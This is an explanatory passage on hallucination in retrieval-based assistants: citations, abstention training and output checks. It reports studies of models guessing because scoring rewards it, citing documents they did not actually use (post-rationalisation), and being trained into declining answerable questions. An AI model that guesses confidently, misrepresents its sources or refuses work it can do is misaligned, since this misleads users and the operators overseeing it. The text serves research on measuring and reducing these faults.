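A model can also be given the right passage and still answer from its training. In one of the Stanford examples, Ask Practical Law AI gave "undue burden" as the standard for abortion cases. The Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022, and all three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal. The old standard had been law for decades, so it was probably common in the training data. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a model may follow a widely repeated rule from training even when the context contains a more specific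 one.

An engineer who sees only the reply cannot easily tell this apart from a misreading. One test is to change the number in the policy passage from 30 days to 47 and ask again several times. If the assistant keeps answering "30 days", the number comes from somewhere other than the passage, most likely the weights. If it answers "47 days", it is using the passage.

Finally, the source itself may be false. *Hallucination Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), a review, lists unverified material, outdated pages and deliberate poisoning of a document collection as causes. It also warns that modern search systems increasingly favour text written by language models over text by people. If an airline drafts its help pages with a model and nobody corrects a wrong refund window, its assistant may later retrieve and repeat the error. A better search system or a better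 model would not reliably fix this.

### Effects on the three failures

Retrieval is the most direct way to fix outdated answers, because an airline, for example, can replace a policy page in minutes without retraining the model. The improvement depends on how well the operator keeps old pages out of the search results.

HalluHard gives the clearest estimate of the effect on hallucinations, an average reduction of 29% to 50% in unsupported claims on difficult questions. LinkedIn's results suggest that the reduction could be larger for a support assistant with strict instructions and a small, well-kept set of documents. The Korean assistant shows that retrieval does not guarantee a low hallucination rate.

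Retrieval helps least with untraceable processing. It adds a record of the passages, but the training data and the computation remain as obscure as before. Outsiders often cannot see even the full record of passages. The legal tools displayed the documents they had found but not the exact excerpts they gave to the model, so when a reply ignored a key sentence, Magesh and colleagues could not tell whether the model had overlooked it or had never received it.

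## Citations and whether they support the answer

Most users never see the passages a service retrieves. They see a citation, usually a numbered link beside a sentence. How much a citation is worth depends on four things:

- Existence: whether the link leads to a real document.
- Support: whether the document states what the reply claims.
- Coverage: whether every factual claim in the reply has a citation.
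- Use: whether the model relied on the document when it produced the claim.

A reader with a browser and some patience can check existence, support and coverage. Checking use requires experiments on the model.

### Precision and recall

Researchers usually summarise support and coverage with two numbers:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

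$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims with a supporting citation}}{\text{all claims}}$$

Suppose the airline's assistant makes five claims about refunds and provides four links.

| Claim | Link | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund window is 30 days | Refund policy | Yes |
| It starts on the day of purchase | Refund policy | Yes |
| The money goes back to the original card | Baggage rules | No |
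| This takes seven working days | Dead link | No |
| Sale tickets are non-refundable | None | No link |

Two of the four links support their claims, so precision is 50%. Two of the five claims have a supporting link, so recall is 40%. The assistant could raise its precision to 100% by dropping the two links that don't support their claims, but recall would still be 40%.

Neither number measures whether an answer is true. The claim about sale tickets may be correct, while an outdated reply of "90 days" that links to the airline's old policy page would score 100% on both.

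Trivial citations can also inflate precision. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model cites documents for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the answer, three months.

### Dead and invented links

The best-known invented sources are court cases in legal filings, but AI search tools have also invented links to news articles. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave excerpts to eight tools, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for each excerpt returned the original article in the first three results.

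According to the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, the tools answered over 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Across Grok 3's 200 queries, 154 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 replies and never declined to answer. Content agreements with publishers did not guarantee accuracy, as ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has such an agreement with OpenAI.

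Few people use a chatbot to identify a pasted excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers blocked the tools' web crawlers, which made correct answers harder to give, though a tool could still have declined to answer. The results are a poor estimate of error rates in ordinary use, especially for today's models, but they show that a tool with live search can invent a web address.

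Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked links from ten systems, including two research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports with citations. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not work. The researchers then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented. The true rates could be lower, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

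Of the two research agents, Google's produced about 113 links per report and apparently invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's produced about 41 and invented 3.5%. Long reports therefore don't have to contain many invented links.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for checking links, the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for each model. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because websites blocked automated visits.

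### Working links that do not support the claim

A citation's link can work and lead to a relevant page that does not support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on a set of 130 research questions. Software tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for five of the models.

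| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An earlier audit of research agents, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues' *DeepTRACE* (2025), found a similar range, with citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

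Onweller and colleagues found that models' citations supported a smaller share of their claims when the models could search more. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages.

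The scoring method may explain some of this. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the preceding sentences that have no link. If the model meant to cite only the last sentence, the earlier sentences may fail the test. Reports based on more searches could contain more such passages, but this seems unlikely to account for a drop as large as GPT-5.4's.

Some unsupported details probably come from the model's training. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which OpenAI's research agent credited a paper to Kulkarni, who was not among its authors. Kulkarni had published a different paper on the same subject, and the researchers suspect that paper was in the model's training data.

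### News answers in 14 languages

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study of news answers that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context and other qualities.

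Forty-five percent of the replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

Much of Gemini's rate came from missing links. It linked to no specific page in 42% of its replies. It also tended to write phrases such as "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. The wording of the questions may have encouraged this, because each one began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Gemini's rate for ordinary questions could therefore be lower.

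Perplexity, by contrast, tended to list too many sources. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that create an impression of research without supporting the claims.

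The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Among the replies it assessed, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but the differences between assistants are too large for that stake to explain.

### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

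Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results and give short generated answers with links. Two audits from 2026 reached very different conclusions about them.

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected overviews for trending searches in March and April, split them into 98,020 claims and used a language model to compare the claims with the cited pages. By this measure, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. The cited pages did not mention most of these, but they contradicted 2.7% of all claims. For example, one overview said that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

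The researchers could not read posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would be about 5.3%.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September. They estimate that, of the cited statements they could check, the cited pages supported only 56.7%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's AI overview included advice to keep the child awake, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

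The health subject matter does not explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues found only about 5% of claims unsupported in their 74 health overviews. The questions differed more, since Agnoli and colleagues used medical benchmark questions that averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search.

The two audits also applied different standards. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages cited for that statement. A claim supported by one cited page but linked to another could therefore pass the first audit and fail the second. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for their classifier being stricter than human judges, but the corrected share of supported statements could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

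Another 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews were factual claims without a citation. Recall was only about 40%, even after the researchers excluded headings, conversational text and statements they could not check.

### Correct and faithful citations

A model can answer from its weights and then cite a document that happens to support the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also helped cause the model to make it.

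In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document says that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is correct and faithful. If the model answers from its training and then cites the first document because it matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful, even though the reply is identical. If the model cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

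An unfaithful citation may do the airline no harm until its policy changes. The assistant could then keep generating "30 days" from its weights while linking to a page that now lists 14.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model from the company Cohere designed for answering from documents:

1. The model answered questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, and added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase.
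3. The model answered again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document.

If a model cites an unrelated passage that has a phrase such as "Emperor penguin" added at the end, it is probably matching words, because the phrase alone doesn't support any claim. When researchers added such a phrase to a random document and the phrase reappeared in the model's answer, the model cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% when they added the phrase to a relevant document that the model had not cited before, and 55% when they added it to a document that the model had already cited for something else.

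These percentages lack a comparison with unaltered documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, when they repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model. In one version, they added a phrase to documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer and counted any citation of those documents. The rate was 79% to 90% with the phrase and 100% without it. The high rate came from the choice of documents, so a study that counts citations this way cannot attribute them to the added phrase.

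The version with relevant but uncited documents held up better. With the added words, the model cited the altered document for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third and 2.9% in a set based on web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

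Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the test doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The test measures how easily a few copied words can attract a citation, and in normal use nobody adds those words. Four words can also carry much of a claim, so a model that cites the altered passage may have some reason to. On the other hand, a model that keeps citing the Ledger article may still have answered from its weights, and the test would not detect this.

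Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two were misled about as often as the original model and the third slightly more often. Rewarding correct answers apparently does not teach a model to cite faithfully.

Some services add citations after the model has finished its answer. Wallat and colleagues consider these citations unfaithful by design, because a document found afterwards cannot have influenced the answer.

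The health audit is consistent with post-rationalisation but does not prove it. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Overviews whose individual statements were better supported did not score higher either. Gemini may have answered mostly from its weights, or the cited pages may have been incomplete or outdated.

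### Whether readers open the links

A link helps readers verify an answer only if they open it. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they check, so the real share could be lower. Agnoli and colleagues, citing Pew Research Center research, state that users rarely check an AI Overview against its sources.

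Overviews also seem to discourage people from visiting other pages. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without improving reported satisfaction. Some users may have needed no further information.

Yet a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues, cited by Agnoli and colleagues, found that people trusted answers more when the answers included citations. The reputation of the source matters too. The Tow Center quotes a BBC report that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, "even if it's incorrect". Reeves makes a similar point about news brands in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026).

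If few readers open the links, a bad citation can raise trust in an answer almost as much as a good one. Errors in the answer may also reduce trust in the cited publisher. In a BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

Checking citations can also take too long. At two minutes per link, a reader would need almost four hours to check the 113 links in an average report from Google's research agent. An airline can make checking much easier by giving one link per rule that opens the policy page at the relevant sentence.

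### What a citation reveals about processing

A correct citation lets a customer verify "30 days" even if the model took the number from its weights, so the citation doesn't need to be faithful for this purpose. Faithfulness matters more to the operator, which needs to know whether the answer will change when the page does.

A citation alone does not show whether the model used the cited source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the faithfulness of citations as "a critical, unverified assumption". The operator can test it by changing a number in the retrieved passage and asking again, and Wallat and colleagues propose the same kind of test. However, a model that detects the change might switch to another source and give the same answer. Customers cannot run such a test because they do not control the context.

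Citations name a source for a particular claim, which logs often don't. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that records of a research agent's actions may show what it did without showing which source supports each claim. If an agent opened 60 pages before writing a report, a citation narrows an engineer's search to one or two of them. It doesn't show which training documents influenced the answer.

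If the assistant links to the old policy page beside "90 days", the airline's engineer has good reason to check that page first. If the engineer removes the page and the assistant still says "90 days" but links to a different page, it probably got the number elsewhere and only attached the link to it.

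## Training and instructing models to decline

When the search finds no page about a customer's fare, the airline's assistant should say so and pass the question to staff. Models often guess instead, partly because of how developers score them. An operator can use the system prompt to tell the model to be more cautious, and a developer can train the model under a different scoring rule.

### Why guessing wins under ordinary scoring

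Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such a rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Researchers compared two OpenAI models on the SimpleQA questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's stayed at about 20%, which shows that o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often.

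Developers use such scores to choose training methods and to decide which models to release. The same scoring rule can also serve as a training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers soon declined almost no questions, while a model that lost a point for each wrong answer kept declining some.

### The confidence threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering then pays on average when:

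$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \iff p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

An operator can work out $L$ from its own costs. If a correct automatic answer saves the airline £5 in staff time and a wrong one costs £200, then $L$ is 40 and the threshold is 40/41, or about 97.6%. An answer with a 95% chance of being right would lose the airline £5.25 on average, and one with a 99% chance would gain it £2.95.

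This calculation assumes that staff time is the only cost of passing a question to staff. If each handover also cost £10 in goodwill, the threshold would drop to about 92.7%. The threshold applies to each question separately, so an assistant that is right 98% of the time overall should still decline the questions it is unsure about.

### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

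They tested four leading models of the time on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested a simple mitigation in which the model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it says "I don't know". The table shows average scores per question with and without this mitigation.

| Model | Rule not stated, penalty 0 | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, penalty 0 | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
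|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the mitigation lowered for every model. A developer that cares about accuracy would therefore reject the mitigation, even though it cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%. When the rule was stated, the mitigation raised every score, including those at penalties of 3 and 9.

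The mitigation also helped in the second column, so much of this change comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. The gains in the third column come from a change in procedure. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers there.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. A model's score is negative exactly when the share of its answers that are correct is below the threshold. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of each model's answers were correct, although the prompt told the models to answer only when more than 75% confident. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but not often enough. If Gemini had answered as it did when the prompt stated no rule, it would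 have scored about −0.13 at a penalty of 3 and −1.81 at a penalty of 9.

The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would favour a cautious system, but it does not test whether models would hallucinate less if developers adopted that rule.

### How well instructions work

Other studies found that models responded even less to stated penalties. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 frontier models questions on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

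In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also asked ten models how confident they were, then used software to apply the threshold to the stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, this raised every model's average score at penalties of 10 or more, but all ten scores stayed below zero. The models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash reported 89% on average, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, was about 50 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to act on it, though on these questions their stated confidence was also inaccurate.

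The wording of the prompts may explain why the models in the open-rubric experiment answered more often. Kalai and colleagues stated the confidence threshold outright, while Mohamadi and colleagues gave a penalty and asked the model to maximise its expected score.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the wording of the instruction to decline for 12 versions of small open models. With Kalai and colleagues' rule at a 75% threshold, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Permission to abstain, with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

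Larger models may follow an instructed confidence threshold somewhat better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, when given no threshold, was more likely to decline than answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. It followed instructed thresholds imperfectly. An airline that needs a threshold of 97.6% could not rely on either the model's default behaviour or its response to instructions.

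Plain instructions to abstain seem to work better when the model has to judge whether a supplied text contains the answer. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) told GPT-4o to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, and its hallucination rate on 50 questions fell from 30% to zero. It also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered from the text. The test is small and the model is old, but the task resembles that of an assistant answering from a policy page. Without a document, such an instruction can fail. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

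### Training that rewards abstention

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained Qwen3 models with what they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward:

1. The model writes several responses to a prompt.
2. Software retrieves relevant passages from web pages collected in advance.
3. A larger model checks whether the passages contradict anything in each response.
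4. A response earns 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the same reward as a correct answer. A model trained on this reward alone could maximise it by declining every question. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding a second term to the training objective that penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

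Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used a three-way reward instead. A correct answer receives 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" an adjustable amount $r$. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the probability $p$ of being correct is above $(1+r)/2$. With $r$ at 0.3, the threshold is 65%. With $r$ at −0.5, it is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing on a four-option question. Neither of the two models they trained with this setting ever declined to answer.

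Mohamadi and colleagues also trained models with three-way rewards, but kept the reward for abstention at zero and varied the penalty for errors. The table compares results from the three studies. Figures marked "about" are derived from the published ones.

| Model and questions | Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA (obscure facts) | Instruction only | about 20% | 71% | about 8% |
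| | Binary reward | about 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA (graduate science) | Instruction only | about 49% | 50% | about 1% |
| | Binary reward | about 44% | 28% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B, medical exams | "I don't know" option only | 65% | 27% | 7% |
| | Three-way reward, $r$ = 0.3 | 48% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, competition mathematics | Trained with no penalty | 89% | 11% | about 0% |
| | Trained with a penalty of 10 | about 63% | 3% | 34% |

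Training reduced wrong answers far more than an instruction or an extra option did, but the number of correct answers lost for each wrong one removed varied widely. On PopQA, training removed about 18 wrong answers for each correct one lost, and on GPQA it removed about five. The medical model lost roughly one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided, and the mathematics model lost three. A model that starts out wrong most of the time loses fewer correct answers for each error it avoids, because it has more errors to remove.

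The medical results are the least certain because Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions. Their smaller settings of $r$ also showed little benefit over giving the untrained model an "I don't know" option. With $r$ at zero, the trained Qwen model got 56% right and 27% wrong, compared with 65% and 27% for the untrained model with that option.

### How training can end in constant refusal

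Jha and colleagues' other model, Granite 2B, declined every question when $r$ was 0.3. Before training, it had answered 47% of questions correctly, well below the 65% threshold. If it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, declining everything was its best policy. Mohamadi and colleagues saw the same outcome on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training, but only about 10% later.

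*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" of this kind early in training. Many training methods compare several responses to the same question. When none of them is correct, the ones that decline rank highest, so a model that is still often wrong learns to decline before it learns to answer.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* why a model that has almost stopped answering questions may stay that way. The KL anchor is the part of the training objective that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. If the model answers a question with probability $a$, the effects of the reward and the KL anchor are both proportional to $a(1-a)$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both effects weaken as the model stops answering. The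 average reward still rises towards zero because the model gives fewer wrong answers, so an engineer who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

The mathematics is based on the assumptions that answering everything would lose points on average and that each training update shifts the model's willingness to answer across many questions. In a live test, it took no more than ten training steps for a model with 1.5 billion weights to stop answering questions it could still solve.

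The training method can also change the penalty without anyone noticing. A common method rescales the rewards within each group of responses. If only one response in the group attempts an answer, rescaling preserves the sign of its reward but not its size. Che and colleagues show that a penalty of 4.5, which should produce a threshold of 82%, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which produces a threshold of 50%.

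One recommendation is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and to apply the confidence threshold for declining only when the service is running. An operator could then change the threshold without retraining. Useful confidence reports are hard to get, however. When Moon tried to train a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model to produce them, two of three versions reported 29% for nearly every answer. A similar attempt with Qwen2.5 7B went better.

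A small change to the prompt can also undo much of a model's learned caution. Moon trained the OLMo model to decline according to a stated threshold, and at 75% it answered only 1% of questions. After Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. An airline's system prompt could easily contain such a line, so the operator should test abstention with the complete prompt used in deployment.

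More training does not always help, either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) reports 12 reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-14B, in four variants, with no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so training on more questions might have worked. A separate model that decided which answers to release scored higher on both question sets than a filter based on the original model's confidence. On one of the sets, however, it scored lower than a system that declines every question.

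### The costs of declining

Researchers can measure how many refusals are needless by asking the same questions again and requiring an answer. When Chen and colleagues did this on PopQA, their trained model got 20.6% right, compared with about 18% when it could decline. This means only about 5% of its refusals had replaced a correct answer. Needless refusals were more common in one of Moon's models, which declined 483 of 500 questions when given the "I abstain" line and a 50% threshold. It had answered 32% of those 483 correctly when it was not allowed to abstain.

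Declining can be the right choice even when the model would have answered correctly. For example, an airline whose threshold for answering is 97.6% would want the model to decline a question it had a 60% chance of getting right.

A lost correct answer costs the airline £5 and a wrong answer costs it £200, so declining would save a lot of money even if the assistant, like the mathematics model, lost three correct answers for each error it avoided. But only 95.8% of the answers the mathematics model still gave were right. At that accuracy on refund questions, the assistant would lose the airline about £3.60 per answer, so the airline would do better to send every question to staff.

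Customers may prefer a confident reply. Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence, using models in place of human judges. Training a model only to score well with such a judge raised the share of false claims in its long answers from 62% to 65%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

With the binary reward, however, the model became more cautious and the same judges still liked its general replies almost as much as before. Its biographies shrank from 30 claims to about 14 on average, but the claims it removed were mostly errors, as the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. These tests cannot show how a customer at an airport would react to "I don't know", so an airline would have to measure that itself.

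### Whether benchmarks and developers penalise errors

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from mid-2025 leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The grading instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so guessing could still score higher than saying "I don't know".

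Some later scores penalise errors. AA-Omniscience subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Kalai and colleagues cite a similar net score in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank no answer below a correct one and above a wrong one, but don't assign numerical values. Adoption is therefore partial, and a penalty of one point per wrong answer is still far too mild for a service with costs like the airline's.

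Open rubrics are also limited because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An operator can put one in the system prompt but must then rely on the model to follow it.

Even the cautious Gemini 4 Argon would score below zero on AA-Omniscience at the airline's penalty of 40, because about 96% of the answers it gave were right and the airline needs 97.6% to break even.

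## Checking an answer before the user sees it

An operator can run an output check on each finished answer and hold back those that fail, rather than relying only on the model to decline to answer. The check can compare the answer with the same model's other answers, that model's internal activity, the retrieved documents or formal rules, or it can use a second model to judge the answer. Every method misses some errors and flags some correct answers.

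### What a flag is worth

Suppose the airline's assistant gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong answers but also flags 10% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, 135 in total, and lets 10 errors through. Only about 30% of the flagged answers are wrong, because correct answers are much more common.

If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ the catch rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, then:

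$$\text{share of flags that are wrong answers} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies the same check to services with different error rates.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 70 | 77% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 30% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | about 100 | 4% |

A check that does well on a difficult benchmark may therefore produce mostly false alarms in a service that is usually right.

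The check can still be worth running. A correct automatic answer saves the airline £5 and a wrong one costs it £200, so sending all 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, would lose £5,250. If the airline passes the 135 flagged answers to staff, the other 865 save a net £2,275, before the cost of the check. About 98.8% of those 865 answers are right, above the 97.6% the airline needs to break even.

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so an operator cannot use it alone to predict false alarms.

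### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that has learned a fact tends to repeat it, while a model that is guessing tends to give different answers. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to check GPT-3 without any documents. One version works as follows:

1. The model writes a reply at a temperature of 0, then 20 more replies to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.
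2. For each sentence in the first reply, a language model answers whether each of the other 20 replies supports it.
3. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, and the average is the sentence's risk score. If 15 of the 20 replies do not support a sentence, it scores 0.75.

The test passages had about eight sentences each, so checking one passage this way required generating 20 extra passages and asking about 160 yes-or-no questions. Annotators had found errors in 73% of the sentences, so flagging every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. In most support services, it would be right far less often.

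Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. Suppose the airline's assistant answers the refund question five times:

- "You have 30 days."
- "The refund window is 30 days."
- "Our refund window lasts 30 days."
- "You have 60 days."
- "You have 90 days."

Software puts two answers in the same group if each one follows from the other, given the question. A language model can make this comparison, as can an entailment model, a smaller network trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Here the first three answers form one group and the other two stand alone. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is:

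$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

Five answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would give about 1.61. The operator chooses a threshold above which the service declines to answer or searches again. This version only counts how many answers share each meaning. Another version also uses the model's token probabilities, but the two performed similarly.

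The entropy depends on how the software groups the answers. If the third answer were "30 days from purchase", strict software might put it in a separate group because it adds a detail, and the entropy would rise to 1.33 even though the answers disagree no more than before. The same problem occurred when Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, so the method wrongly predicted an error.

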